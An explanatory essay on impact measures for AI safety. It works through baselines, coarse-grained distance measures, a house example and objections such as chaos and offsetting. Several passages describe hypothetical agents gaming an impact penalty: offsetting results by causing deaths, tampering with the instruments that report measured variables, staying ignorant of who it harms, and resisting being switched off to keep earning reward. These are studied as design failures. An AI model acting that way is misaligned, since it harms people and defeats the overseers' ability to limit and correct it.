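# Two meanings of impact in AI safety: distance between predicted worlds and change in what can be achieved

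## Impact penalties and the two meanings of impact

An impact measure assigns a number to how much an action, or a course of action, changes things. AI safety researchers want such a number so that they can subtract it, as an impact penalty, from the score an AI system earns on its task. A system built to maximise the remaining score has a reason to do its task without changing much else, even if its designers haven't listed every change they would object to.

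Nobody has settled how to compute an impact penalty, partly because "impact" has two meanings. It can mean how different the world becomes or how much an event changes what somebody can do. The two meanings often agree, but when they don't, a penalty based on one can permit an action that a penalty based on the other would deter.

### Side effects

A side effect is a change the task did not call for. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent (a system that acts) whose task is to get from one point to another as fast as possible, with a vase standing on the shortest path. The designers rewarded speed and did not account for the vase in the reward, so the best-scoring agent breaks the vase even though nothing has malfunctioned. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba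 and Meulemans, 2021) covers only side effects of this kind, which would remain even if the system found the best possible behaviour for its reward.

In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) explain why they expect the obvious fix, mentioning the vase, to stop working as systems become more powerful. A system could filter spam by shutting down the internet, or cure a patient's cancer by killing the patient. A designer can add a clause against killing, but a more powerful system has more ways to do damage, so the designer must also rule out imprisonment, then loss of happiness, then loss of liberty, and the list has no natural end.

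Lindner and colleagues describe the same difficulty in terms of reward. They split the reward a designer would ideally write into a task part and an environment part, which covers how the system should treat everything else. The task part is fairly easy to write, since the designer built the system for that task and has thought about it. The environment part has to cover whatever could happen outside the task. This resembles the frame problem, an old puzzle in AI about how to state everything that an action leaves unchanged. They borrow a partial solution from Shah and colleagues (2019), which is that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a penalty on large changes is a rough substitute for the environment part.

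"Change little" might also be easier to state than "change nothing that matters". Yudkowsky (2015) argues in *Safe impact measure* that, because whatever people care about is part of everything, a measure of impact on everything could serve as an upper bound on impact on what they care about. This bound may be much simpler than a direct measure of that impact. He supports the argument with a thought experiment in which aliens with quite different minds work on the same problem and could plausibly arrive at a measure that humans would also regard as safe. Victoria Krakovna, interviewed on the podcast AXRP (2021), called the approach "minimalistic value alignment", since the agent may not do quite what people want but would at least not turn everything into paperclips.

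A bound on impact is useful only if some plans have low measured impact, yet every act disturbs countless particles. Yudkowsky therefore requires that a safe measure register every change to a variable a human might care about, and that it not raise so many false alarms that no plan counts as low-impact. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, doubt that anyone can meet the second requirement without bringing human concerns back in, because someone has to decide which changes are significant. If they are right, "change little" is still shorter than a full account of human values, but it is not neutral between values. Much of the disagreement over impact measures is then about how much of those values a measure must include.

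Researchers also want impact penalties for different purposes. *Four Ways An Impact Measure Could Help Alignment* (Barnett, 2019) describes four. The first is to restrain a system that is still learning what people want, with a penalty that fades as the system gathers evidence. The second is to restrain a system that developers do not yet trust, only while they test it. The third is to place a standing limit on systems with narrow jobs, such as Oracles, which are meant to affect the world only through their answers to questions. The fourth is to clarify the concept of impact, which Barnett thinks could be worthwhile even if no one ever deploys a penalty.

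### The general form

Armstrong and Levinstein write the combined score as

U = u − μR

where u is the task score, R is the impact measure and μ is a weight that fixes how much a unit of impact costs.

Armstrong and Levinstein require u to have an upper limit. Armstrong's earlier post *The mathematics of reduced impact* (2012) shows why, using a system that earns a point for each paperclip up to a thousand and nothing for any further clip. If doing nothing earns no points and incurs no penalty, then any plan with a penalty μR above 1,000 scores below zero and is worse than doing nothing, however many clips it makes. Without the limit, a plan that makes ten billion clips and incurs a penalty of nine billion would still score one billion. Armstrong and Levinstein add that a score near the limit should not be too hard to reach, because a system that finds the last few points difficult would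 have a reason to keep accepting more impact to get them.

The weight μ must be chosen as carefully as the limit. Krakovna and colleagues compare breaking the vase with breaking eggs to make an omelette. Both are irreversible, but the designers want only the second. Suppose, for illustration, that each breakage has an impact of 10, going round the vase lowers the task score by 1 point, and making the omelette raises it by 50. The agent spares the vase if 10μ is more than 1 and makes the omelette if 10μ is less than 50, so any weight between 0.1 and 5 gives the wanted behaviour in both cases. The agent breaks the vase if the weight is below that range and doesn't make the omelette if it is above. A flat prohibition on irreversible acts would forbid the omelette however many points it was worth.

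Krakovna and colleagues apply the penalty at every time step, whereas Armstrong and Levinstein apply it once to the whole future, but both penalties have the same three parts. Naiff and Goel list these as a baseline to compare with, a deviation measure to quantify the difference, and a world model to predict what an action will lead to. The system needs the world model because it must count the penalty before acting, when it can only predict the action's impact.

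### What to compare with

The simplest baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began work. This baseline fails where the world changes by itself, because it can lead the agent to interfere with other people's business to keep things as they were. Krakovna and colleagues show this in a small simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry diner. Once the diner has eaten the dish, no one can restore the starting state, so an agent penalised for departures from it has a reason to take the dish off the belt before it reaches the diner.

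Armstrong and Levinstein instead use a comparison world in which nobody ever succeeded in switching the system on. To define that world, they route the start signal through a wire that passes through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking the signal. The system then compares two forecasts, one given that the signal arrived and one given that it did not. This works even if the signal is almost certain to arrive, because a forecast that assumes an event does not depend on how likely the event was.

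The inaction baseline is closely related, but in its comparison world the system is on and does nothing from the start. Lindner and colleagues point out that the two baselines can differ, because a machine's mere presence may affect its surroundings. Both solve the sushi problem, since the diner eats the dish in the comparison world too. Under both, however, the penalty covers every lasting result of the system's work, including results people wanted. This can give the system a reason to cancel those results afterwards, which is known as offsetting.

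The stepwise inaction baseline removes that reason. At each step, it compares the present with what would have happened if the system had done nothing instead of taking its latest action. The system is therefore penalized once for each change, when it makes the change, and undoing it later doesn't reduce the penalty. But the comparison must also include later effects. If the system puts a vase on a moving belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is already part of the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues therefore run both worlds forward, assuming the system does nothing more, and compare what follows.

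"Doing nothing" can also cause harm. Naiff and Goel give the example of a self-driving car entering a bend, where inaction means a crash. Lindner and colleagues regard finding a safe baseline for such continuous tasks as an open problem that researchers must solve before using impact penalties there.

### Two readings of impact

A baseline determines which two situations the system compares, but not what counts as a big difference between them. Barnett gives two answers. The first, the distance reading, is that impact is a "distance between two representations of the world", which here are two predicted worlds. The second, the ability reading, is that impact is a change in what we are able to achieve. More generally, the agent whose abilities change may be a person or the system itself.

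The distance reading came first. Armstrong's 2012 post proposed that a system forecast the future with and without its own intervention and be penalized for the difference between the forecasts. Yudkowsky's entry, last updated in December 2015, described finding a safe measure as an unsolved problem. Armstrong and Levinstein's paper is also dated 2015, although Armstrong (2017), in *[LINK] Paper on reduced impact ideas*, announced it only in May 2017. The early literature was small. Barnett, in *Understanding Recent Impact Measures* (2019), recalls that his survey of it found four papers, including Armstrong's original post.

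In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues introduced relative reachability, which penalizes an agent for making states of the world harder to reach than they would be under the baseline. This is partway to the second meaning of impact, since the penalty still refers to states but measures how reachable they are.

Later that year, Turner's *Towards a New Impact Measure* (2018) addressed a dilemma about which effects to penalise. Penalising an agent for all effects on the world gives it a reason to stop other people from producing any, while penalising it only for its own gives it a reason to get other people to produce them on its behalf. Turner came to think that the fault lay in the phrase "effects on the world", and proposed measuring changes in the ability to achieve goals instead. His method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), penalises an agent for changing, up or down, how well it could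 do on a set of goals nobody has asked it to pursue. Lindner and colleagues cite two 2020 papers that developed the idea, one by Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli and a follow-up that applied AUP in more complex environments.

### A house with four acts to compare

We can apply both readings to the same events in a small example. A house has a hall that opens onto a kitchen, a study and a locked cellar. The garden is beyond the kitchen. A robot and the resident are in the hall.

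Twelve yes/no variables describe the house. Ten of them record, for each of ten walls, whether it still has its original colour. The eleventh records whether the study door is locked for good, and the twelfth whether the robot holds the cellar key. At the start every wall has its original colour, the study is open and the robot does not have the key. The robot can do one of four things:

- wait;
- repaint all ten walls, permanently, in a new colour;
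- lock the study for good, so that neither robot nor resident can ever enter it;
- take the cellar key.

Each act takes one step and leaves both parties in the hall. Nothing else in the house changes during that step. The starting state and the result of waiting are therefore the same, so for a single act it doesn't matter which one is the baseline, and any disagreement about its impact must come from the deviation measure.

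The house also illustrates some terms from reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. A state is a complete description of the situation at one moment, which in the house means the twelve variables and the positions of the robot and the resident. An action is what the agent does in one step. Besides the four acts, the robot can walk to an adjoining room if the way is open. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state, or a probability to each possible action. An action may have several possible results, and the world model gives their probabilities, but in the house each action has one certain result.

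Rewards that arrive later usually count for less. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less. A reward k steps away is multiplied by γᵏ. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the robot would earn one point for reaching the garden, which is two steps away through the kitchen. The point is now worth 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. If the robot waits one step before setting out, the point arrives after three steps and is worth about 0.73.

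Those two figures are Q-values. The Q-value of an action is the total discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts as well as possible afterwards. For the garden goal, walking to the kitchen has a Q-value of 0.81 and waiting has a Q-value of about 0.73. A Q-value depends on the goal as well as the action, and one can compute it for goals the robot will never pursue. The ability reading relies on such values to measure what an agent could achieve if it tried.

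In *Deducing Impact*, Turner (2019) gave readers fifteen minutes to work out why some events seem like a big deal to people and others don't. He reminded them that a traffic jam matters to a commuter who is late but hardly to anyone else, and that an event everyone has long expected may have no impact when it happens. The house example makes a quicker exercise. Which action has the most impact: waiting, repainting the walls, or locking the study and taking the key?

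## Impact as a distance between two predicted worlds

On the distance reading, the act with the most impact is the one that leaves the house least like it would have been if the robot had waited. Repainting ranks first if each wall is listed separately and the changes are added up, because it then changes ten of the twelve variables. Anyone measuring distance in the real world faces the same choices, without a ready-made list of variables.

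### Two forecasts and a random event

Armstrong's 2012 post starts from the remark that the most useful thing to know about a very powerful AI is its goals, because they will determine what the future looks like. Conversely, Armstrong argued, if a system has little impact, its goals should matter little to a forecast, and the world should look much the same whether or not the system had ever existed.

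To make the comparison exact, he imagined two AIs. The first, the master, can only write the source code of the second, the disciple. The disciple then acts in the world and, in his example, makes paperclips in an open factory. The code travels through an unreliable wire, like the start signal in Armstrong and Levinstein's design, so whether it gets through is random. If it does (event X), the disciple runs. If it doesn't (¬X), no disciple ever runs.

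Before choosing a program, the master compares its forecast given X with its forecast given ¬X, and the difference is the penalty. Each forecast is a probability distribution over possible futures. The master still has to locate X in its own world model, which Armstrong counted as a remaining problem, though a simpler one than those raised by other ways of defining the comparison world. He also set aside the effects that the first successful low-impact AI would have just by succeeding. One remedy he tentatively suggested was committing to run a million such experiments, so that no single run would matter much.

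Armstrong and Levinstein keep X and the two forecasts but drop the master, so the AI whose start depends on X computes its own penalty.

### The trouble with complete worlds

The simplest way to compare the forecasts is to take the absolute difference between P(w | X) and P(w | ¬X) for every possible world w, then add up the differences. Here P(w | X) is the probability of w given X.

This fails because a complete description of a world includes the AI. A world with a running disciple in it has a probability near zero given ¬X, and a world without one has a probability near zero given X. The two forecasts therefore share practically no worlds, and the gaps between their probabilities add up to about 2, the full probability of 1 from each forecast. The total is about 2 whether the disciple makes a thousand paperclips and stops or turns the planet into paperclips. A penalty that is the same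 for every plan doesn't affect which plan scores best.

Taking the largest gap instead of the sum doesn't help. A complete world fixes the position of every particle, so each world has at most a minute probability, and the largest gap is minute whatever the disciple does. Kullback–Leibler divergence, the standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another, also fails. It averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, and Armstrong and Levinstein note that the result here is infinite because one forecast gives zero probability to worlds that are possible in the other.

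### Coarse-graining

Coarse-graining solves this problem by treating worlds as the same when they agree on a chosen list of variables. Armstrong's 2012 list included the GDP of every country, the volume of sewage pumped through every city and the ticket prices of travelling circuses. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole, the speed at which Jupiter's moon Io rotates and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Continuous variables, such as air pressure, must first be divided into ranges. Let V be a set of values, one for each variable on the list. All the worlds with the same V form one cell. A cell can contain both worlds with the AI running and worlds without it, so its probability can be positive in both forecasts, which makes the two probabilities meaningful to compare.

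The list includes variables few people care about, such as how fast Io rotates, because it has to be so broad that an AI could not gain great power without disturbing something on it. Armstrong spoke of "twenty (million) questions" in 2012, and the 2015 paper raises the number to twenty billion. Each extra yes/no variable doubles the number of cells, so Armstrong and Levinstein expect plans that disturb none of the variables to quickly become very hard to find as the list grows. Naiff and Goel give another reason for listing things nobody values in themselves. If the Moon disappeared, even people with no interest in it would call that a high-impact event, because many things they do care about would change too.

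The AI only has to predict these billions of variables; nobody has to measure them. They don't need careful definitions either. The closing numbers of the Shanghai exchange could be defined as whatever signal comes out along one particular wire. In a world without a stock exchange, the wire might carry noise, but that world would still fall into some cell. A few variables are too closely tied to X and must stay off the list. One is the AI's own electricity consumption, which differs between X and ¬X even if the AI does nothing significant. The whole county's consumption is acceptable if the AI's share is small compared with the ordinary variation.

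Armstrong admitted in 2012 that the method isn't foolproof. A disciple could in theory take over the cosmos while holding GDP steady or, more plausibly, tamper with the instruments that report GDP to it. He answered that, with a cap on the task score, a few more paperclips would not be worth the risk of disturbing one of so many variables. Armstrong and Levinstein add that the list has to register an AI's first steps towards control, so that the penalty can deter them. Once an AI controls the world, it can set every variable to any value it likes, including the value it would have had anyway.

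A list of variables can also group together worlds that people would find very different, or separate worlds that people would regard as the same. Adding variables reduces the first error but can increase the second.

### The maximum formula

With the cells in place, Armstrong and Levinstein propose this measure:

R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|

For every possible V, the AI finds the gap between V's probability with the AI and without it. The largest gap is the AI's impact, R. Suppose the list had only one entry, whether the Shanghai index ends the year higher than it began. If the probability of a rise is 0.50 without the AI and 0.53 with it, R is 0.03. If the AI would rig the index so that it certainly rises, R is 0.5.

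Armstrong and Levinstein draw the permitted futures as a box in a space with one dimension per variable. The point where there is no AI lies inside the box, and the AI may move about within the walls. The formula applies to whole sets of values, not to each variable separately as the picture suggests, and with many variables this makes a large difference. With twenty yes/no variables, each an independent even chance if the AI is off, there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, equally likely combinations of values. Suppose the AI then makes some of the variables certain to be yes.

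| Variables the AI fixes | Largest gap (the maximum formula) | Half the sum of all gaps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| 20 | nearly 1 | nearly 1 |

The maximum formula hardly registers an AI that has taken control of ten variables out of twenty. With a billion uncertain variables, it would register almost nothing until the AI controlled nearly all of them, which is too late for a measure meant to detect the first steps. Adding variables was supposed to tighten the constraint, but under this formula it can loosen it. Armstrong and Levinstein say that "softer" versions of the maximum might work as well. One such version sums the gaps. The sum responds to the first variable the AI controls, but then rises little between ten controlled variables and twenty.

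A norm is a rule that combines many differences into one size, such as their sum or their maximum. Naiff and Goel apply the maximum at a different step. They describe each state by a vector of features, one number per variable, subtract the baseline's vector, take the largest single difference, and average it over the possible outcomes. One badly disturbed variable is then enough for a high score, however many others are on the list, which is closer to the picture of the box.

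### Informativeness, traces and shape

Armstrong and Levinstein do not rely on cells alone. Another of their measures asks how important it is to know whether the AI ran. If the AI has little impact, then X should be one more fact about the world, no more useful than many others. To make "useful" precise, they take a large set of utility functions, each of which scores possible futures according to some set of preferences. Let u′ be one of these functions and S a collection of other facts about the world. The impact is

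R = max |E(u′ | S and X) − E(u′ | S and ¬X)|

where E is the expected score and the maximum runs over all the utility functions and all the collections of facts. The AI itself might draw up the set of utility functions by guessing what humans could care about, with a variety of others added as a safeguard. Functions that care directly about whether the AI ran have to stay out.

This measure no longer requires a list of physical variables, and because it scores futures against many goals, it is closer to measuring change in what can be achieved. But it requires a common scale for the goals. Multiplying a utility function by ten leaves the preferences it expresses unchanged but makes its gap ten times as large, so whoever sets the scales decides which goal has the largest gap.

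Armstrong had tried a related idea in 2012, comparing how much different pieces of present evidence matter to the two forecasts. In a year without a powerful AI, the name of the next US president matters more than whether some complicated combination of lights and sounds could hack a human mind. If an AI is bent on taking over within the year, the name matters less. A penalty on such reversals would require an AI to use only facts that were going to matter anyway. Armstrong thought this could be very powerful but had no clear way to measure a fact's importance. After the evidence is compressed to remove repetition, every remaining bit looks about equally informative, whether it concerns a president or a plant in the back garden.

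Armstrong and Levinstein also consider defining low impact as undetectability. Suppose someone lived in nineteenth-century London and left no record. If we have a partial description of this person and all the evidence available today, and still cannot tell whether they existed, they probably had very little impact. For an AI, the test is whether an ideal reasoner, looking at the world perhaps fifty years later, could tell that the AI had run.

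An ideal reasoner with all the data might always be able to tell which hypothesis is true, so the measure is how much data it needs. The AI models giving the reasoner a random share ρ of all the information about that later world. R is the smallest share at which the evidence is expected to favour one hypothesis over the other by more than ten to one, a threshold that Armstrong and Levinstein call somewhat arbitrary. An AI that has optimised the whole world leaves traces everywhere, so a tiny share is enough to detect it. To detect a quiet AI, the reasoner might need most of the data. R, as defined, is therefore larger for the quieter AI, and subtracting it from the task score would penalise the wrong one. A working penalty has to reverse it, for instance by using 1 − R.

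A visitor who knows how the house used to be checks its twelve variables in random order until one differs. This takes about 1.2 checks on average after the repainting, and 6.5 after either the locking of the study or the loss of the key. Repainting is therefore the easiest act to detect and has the most impact by this measure, although the resident may mind losing the study far more.

The last measure compares only the shapes of the two distributions, without matching worlds between them. Without a powerful AI, the future could go many ways, so the forecast is spread wide. With an unconstrained one, the future may be so thoroughly optimised that the forecast bunches around a few outcomes. One could compare the means, variances and peaks of the two forecasts and penalise any mismatch. But calculating the variance of a set of worlds still requires a distance between them. Armstrong and Levinstein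 hope the result would be similar under many natural choices of distance. They also point out that such an abstract comparison might miss a world optimised entirely for the AI's goal if its forecast had the right shape. They suggest bounded Bregman divergences, a family of measures that stay finite where Kullback–Leibler divergence does not, but leave open whether any of them would work.

Armstrong's 2012 version compared the lengths of the shortest descriptions of the two futures. He saw a loophole here too, since the shortest description of the future with the disciple might be the master's source code plus the fact that X happened, which could be short no matter how much the disciple did.

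### A distance for any world model

All the variables so far come from a description of the world that people use now. A system that learns may replace its description with a better one, and a distance defined on the old description may then stop working. Arbital's *Low impact*, a companion to Yudkowsky's entry on safe impact measures, takes up this problem.

The simplest measure of impact is the number of variables an action affects. Yudkowsky shows why this number is useless once a system knows enough physics. A one-gram mass on Earth pulls on the Moon and accelerates it by roughly 4 × 10⁻³¹ metres per second squared. Since every act has some such effect on everything it can reach, every act affects the same number of particles. *Worrying about the Vase* describes a "state distance" that instead measures the total displacement of all particles. But if the designers define displacement in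 terms of atoms, and the system then adopts a model of physics that contains only quarks, the new model has no atoms to displace, and a penalty based on this distance falls to zero.

Arbital therefore asks for a distance that applies in any model the system might use. For each model there should be a distance between any two outcomes, and it should obey the usual rules, for example that going from one outcome to another by way of a third is never shorter than going directly. In a model made of atoms it should measure the movement of atoms, and in a model made of quarks or quantum fields it should come to much the same thing. It should also work in the cruder models of an early system, which might describe the world in chess moves or in voxels (the small cubes that make up a three-dimensional image). Designers could then watch the low-impact behaviour while the system was still weak. If π₀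 is the policy of doing nothing and π is any other policy, the penalty is proportional to

E‖(outcome of π₀) − (outcome of π)‖

where the double bars stand for the distance and E for the expected value.

Arbital assumes such a distance for the sake of argument but does not construct one. The requirement matters because a penalty might pass every test in a simple model and fail only once the system had become capable enough to replace that model. Naiff and Goel (2023) considered this as important as the choice of baseline or measure, and knew of little work on it.

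Arbital's formula and Armstrong and Levinstein's also differ in whether they compare forecasts or outcomes. Suppose somebody will toss a fair coin tomorrow and the AI has no influence on the odds. The probability of heads is 0.5 in both forecasts, so the distance between them is zero. An expected distance between outcomes compares the toss in one predicted world with the toss in the other. If the two tosses are independent, they disagree half the time, and with a distance of 1 between heads and tails the expected distance is 0.5. Armstrong gave a similar warning in 2012 about an AI that suspects its existence will move a hurricane but has no idea where to. It should estimate the two probabilities first and then subtract, because if it estimates the difference directly, it will find a large one. The choice matters a great deal in chaotic systems such as the weather.

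A system might also learn its own variables. Taylor and colleagues (2016) consider this for a different purpose, measuring how close a system is to a goal such as a sandwich being in the room. Their system has a world model with a vast number of dimensions, and a function φ reduces each state to a short list of numbers. The distance between two states is the distance between their lists, so φ determines which states count as near. The function has to distinguish a state with a real sandwich from one with a printed picture of a sandwich in front of the camera and a rock of the right weight on the scale, even though the sensors give the same readings in both.

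Taylor and colleagues propose choosing φ so that it helps to predict future observations. Moving the camera would expose the picture, so the two states lead to different predictions and should get different lists. This fails if the system plugs its sensors into a virtual-reality feed programmed to match what a real sandwich would produce, since no future observation would then reveal the difference. They suggest requiring φ to change slowly, so that the virtual-reality state would get a list close to the one from just before the system entered it. An impact penalty built on a learned φ would have the same weakness, because it could assign a distance of zero to two worlds for which the system predicts the same observations, however much they differ otherwise.

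Once a distance between states has been defined, reinforcement learning can use it as a penalty. In *All's Well That Ends Well*, Griffin, Skalse and colleagues (2022) penalise an agent at each step and prove that the total penalty depends only on the agent's final impact. As Naiff and Goel write it, the penalty at each step is γ times the new distance from the baseline, minus the old distance. Suppose the robot takes the cellar key and puts it back on the next step, with γ at 0.9 and a distance of 1 while it holds the key. The first penalty is 0.9. The second is −1, which discounting reduces to −0.9, so the total is zero. Griffin and colleagues tested such penalties in grid worlds, small simulated boards on which an agent moves from square to square, and found that they could prevent side effects while letting the agent finish its task. These tests show that a distance can work as a training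 signal where the designers can write down a sensible one, but they don't provide one for the real world. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites Armstrong and Levinstein among work on impact measures but builds its own method on AUP.

### Scoring the house

In the house, the result of every act is certain and we already have a list of variables, so most of these difficulties disappear. The scores below compare each act with waiting. In the last two rows, we change the list and the weights.

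| Measure | Wait | Repaint ten walls | Lock the study | Take the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of changed variables | 0 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Maximum formula over whole descriptions | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Number of changed variables, with one entry for all the walls together | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Weighted count (each wall 1, study door 20, key 5) | 0 | 10 | 20 | 5 |

By this count, repainting has ten times the impact of either of the other acts. Locking the study and taking the key have the same impact, although the study is lost for good and the robot could presumably return the key. According to an article from the Future of Life Institute, a distance from the default outcome ignores which states remain reachable, so it treats reversible and irreversible effects alike.

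The maximum formula cannot rank the acts. If the robot waits, the original description of the house has probability 1. If it does anything else on the list, that description has probability 0 and a different one has probability 1, so the largest gap is always 1. Summing the gaps always gives 2, so the sum cannot rank the acts either. Both versions record only that the house has moved to another cell, not how far apart the cells are.

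The formula does respond to certainty. Suppose the study lock is faulty and the robot's attempt has only a 30 per cent chance of success. The attempt then scores 0.3, while repainting a wall, which is certain to succeed, scores 1. A robot under this penalty would therefore prefer a 30 per cent risk of permanently closing the study to repainting one wall.

Repainting comes first in the simple count only because the list has ten entries for walls. With one entry for the whole colour scheme, it would tie with the other acts, and with an entry for every brick, it would score in the thousands. The weights matter just as much. If each wall has a weight of 1, locking the study outranks repainting exactly when the study door has a weight above 10. The idea of distance doesn't determine the variables, the weights or the norm, so somebody has to choose them, and those choices produce almost the whole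 ranking.

Armstrong gives an example in which the right weight for a variable depends on what the penalty is for. In *Low impact versus low side effects* (2017), he treats distance as a weighted sum over a huge number of variables, including the average surface temperature of Venus, and supposes that this temperature rises by one degree while an AI is at work. If the penalty is meant to avoid harmful side effects, the temperature should have a low weight, since people would gladly accept slightly different weather on Venus in exchange for a cure for cancer. But if the aim is to contain a powerful AI, the weight should be enormous, perhaps higher than that of anything on Earth, because only an immensely powerful system could heat a planet so far away.

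Basing the weights on physical quantities alone gives worse results. Naiff and Goel repeat Armstrong's argument about an AI that notices it has very slightly unbalanced the Earth. Over a billion years, the imbalance will shift the orbits of the planets by an amount the AI can estimate. If impact is measured by how much mass ends up somewhere else, killing every human has a trivial impact by comparison. Naiff and Goel therefore doubt that a measure can leave out human concerns.

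They think, however, that people may find it easier to agree on which changes are big than on which are good. Two people can disagree about whether an invasion is good and still agree that it is a big change. If they also disagree about size, a cautious designer could compute each person's measure and use the larger. In the house, if the resident gives the locked study a 20 and the owner of the wallpaper shop next door gives the repainted walls a 20, the robot has to treat both locking the study and repainting the walls as high-impact.

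## Objections to measuring distance: chaos, offsetting and freezing the world

Even if the designers agree on the variables, the weights and the norm, a penalty on distance can fail in two ways. It can be the same for every act, which gives the AI no reason to choose one over another, or it can give the AI a reason to do something worse than the side effects the penalty was meant to prevent. Some of these failures come from measuring distance. Others come from the baseline, and a penalty on changes in ability shares them if it uses the same baseline.

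### Every act moves everything

A simple count of affected particles doesn't work as a measure of impact. In Yudkowsky's example, moving a one-gram mass slightly changes its gravitational pull on every atom in the Moon, so by that count moving the mass has as much impact on the Moon as blowing the Moon up.

The obvious fix is to measure the size of each effect. If nothing else acted on the Moon, the pull of one gram would shift it by about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ metres in a year, roughly a tenth of the width of a proton, which is too small to appear in a coarse-grained description.

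That answers the objection for gravity, if the designers make the repair in time. By the time a system has learned enough physics for a simple count to fail, it may be too capable for anyone to switch off. Many small effects also grow into large ones, and measuring size doesn't help with those.

### Chaos and the storm

In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow into large ones. In Naiff and Goel's example, lifting a finger disturbs the weather, the weather delays a conception by a few seconds, and a different person is born, who changes the world in ways the other would not have. Coarse-graining can't remove such differences, because a different person or a storm over a different town is a large difference at any resolution.

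Lindner and colleagues describe how chaos affects an agent with an impact penalty. If the penalty has a large weight, the agent does nothing, because every act looks disastrous. If the designers lower the weight until the agent acts, the penalty no longer separates real harm from ordinary changes in the weather. An agent that has already incurred the full penalty for disturbing the atmosphere incurs no further penalty for choosing where the next hurricane lands. The problem is worst when ordinary acts, such as moving about, set off the chaos. If only unusual acts do, such as firing a weapon, the agent can avoid them and still work. Better prediction makes the problem worse, because the agent can trace more of its effects. But designers can't sensibly make the agent predict badly, because it needs predictions to avoid side effects.

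The best answer is Armstrong's rule of estimating the two forecasts separately and then subtracting. Suppose a storm will hit one of 100 towns, and neither people nor the AI can tell which. The AI's movements disturb the air, so the storm will probably hit a different town than it would have without the AI. But each town's chance of being hit is 1/100 with or without the AI, so every difference is zero and there is no penalty. If we instead draw one storm from each forecast independently and compare the two, they hit different towns 99 per cent of the time.

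| What the AI does | Chance that two separately drawn storms hit different towns | Largest gap between the two forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbs the air by moving about | 0.99 | 0 |
| Steers the storm to one chosen town | 0.99 | 0.99 |

A penalty on the expected distance between outcomes gives the accident and the attack the same score. Subtracting the forecasts tells them apart.

Armstrong and Levinstein reach the same answer using the example of a close election. An AI makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter, who votes for Alice instead of Bob partly because he had apricots instead of biscuits, and Alice wins. They do not count the breakfast as high-impact, because many minor events could have swung such a close election. They look instead at the change the AI could have predicted beforehand. They add that when an AI has difficulty predicting something, its two probabilities tend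 to be closer together, which helps to separate accidental effects from deliberate ones.

The penalty therefore depends on what the AI knows. An AI that could tell how the voter would respond to each breakfast would face a large penalty for changing the result. That seems right, since an AI that could knowingly settle many close decisions would have a great deal of power. But this also gives an AI a reason to stay ignorant. If it releases a poison that will kill one unknown person in a million, each person's chance of death rises by only one in a million. If it finds out who the victim is, that person's chance of death rises by nearly 1, although the act and the death are the same.

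Including aggregate variables, such as the number of storms, partly solves this. Suppose the AI's work creates a second storm, as unpredictable as the first. Each town's chance of being hit rises from 1 in 100 to just under 2 in 100, a change of less than 0.01. But the probability that there are two storms rises from 0 to 1. The separate variables for each town are still necessary, because steering a single storm doesn't change the number of storms.

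Total deaths can serve the same purpose for the poison, but ordinary variation may hide a small number of victims. Suppose a region's annual deaths are normally distributed, with a mean of 10,000 and a standard deviation of 100. If the AI adds 500 deaths, half the sum of the differences between the probabilities that the two forecasts give each possible total is about 0.99. If it adds 10, the figure is about 0.04. Comparing the two averages would register all 10 deaths however much the total varies, but would miss an AI that killed ten people and saved ten others. Using aggregates therefore makes harm to unknown people less likely to go uncounted, but it can still happen.

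Lindner and colleagues also recommend comparing probabilities, averaged over all disturbances that don't come from the agent. In 2021, they knew of no impact penalty that did this. The methods of the time compared the agent's path with one particular baseline path. A penalty on ability can have the same weakness if it makes the same comparison, though perhaps less badly, because whether a storm hits one of 99 distant towns or another makes little difference to whether the resident of the house can reach the garden.

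### Offsetting

An AI can also deliberately keep a total, such as annual deaths, unchanged. Suppose 600,000 people would die in a country next year without the AI, and its cure for cancer would reduce that to 450,000. Under the inaction baseline, the 150,000 lives saved count as impact. The AI can get its full task score for the cure and then cancel this part of the penalty by causing 150,000 deaths another way.

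A longer list makes that plan harder, because the new deaths would show up under other causes, other ages or other places. But the easiest way to restore every entry might then be to let the cured patients die about when cancer would have killed them. As the list describes the world without the AI more closely, the AI has to undo more of its work to match it.

Krakovna and colleagues produced a harmless case of offsetting in simulation. An agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls off the end and breaks. The vase breaks in the inaction world, so the agent takes it off, collects the reward and puts the vase back on the belt. Lindner and colleagues trace the fault to a gap in the reward. The designers reward a sign that the task is complete, the vase being off the belt, but not the result they wanted, an unbroken vase. Keeping the vase intact therefore earns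 the agent nothing further, and the agent is penalized for the difference from the inaction world.

The stepwise inaction baseline removes the reason to offset, even when offsetting would be useful. Lindner and colleagues repeat an example in which an agent goes shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase if the agent leaves the front door open. The stepwise baseline penalises the agent for the broken vase when it opens the door, because the comparison assumes that it does nothing afterwards. Closing the door doesn't reduce that penalty, so the agent has no reason to close it. Naiff and Goel suggest a compromise, in which the agent plans over a limited period and compares the whole plan with inaction from the start of that period. The agent would then have a reason to close the door, but not to reverse changes it made years ago, which other people may have built their plans around. It could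 still offset within the period, and effects that appear after the period would not be penalised.

Another proposal, by Krakovna and others, keeps the original inaction baseline and rewards the agent for every moment the task remains complete. The agent then has a reason to leave the vase off the belt. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to outweigh harmful side effects. Some tasks have no finished state, and an agent that keeps earning reward after finishing has a reason to resist being switched off.

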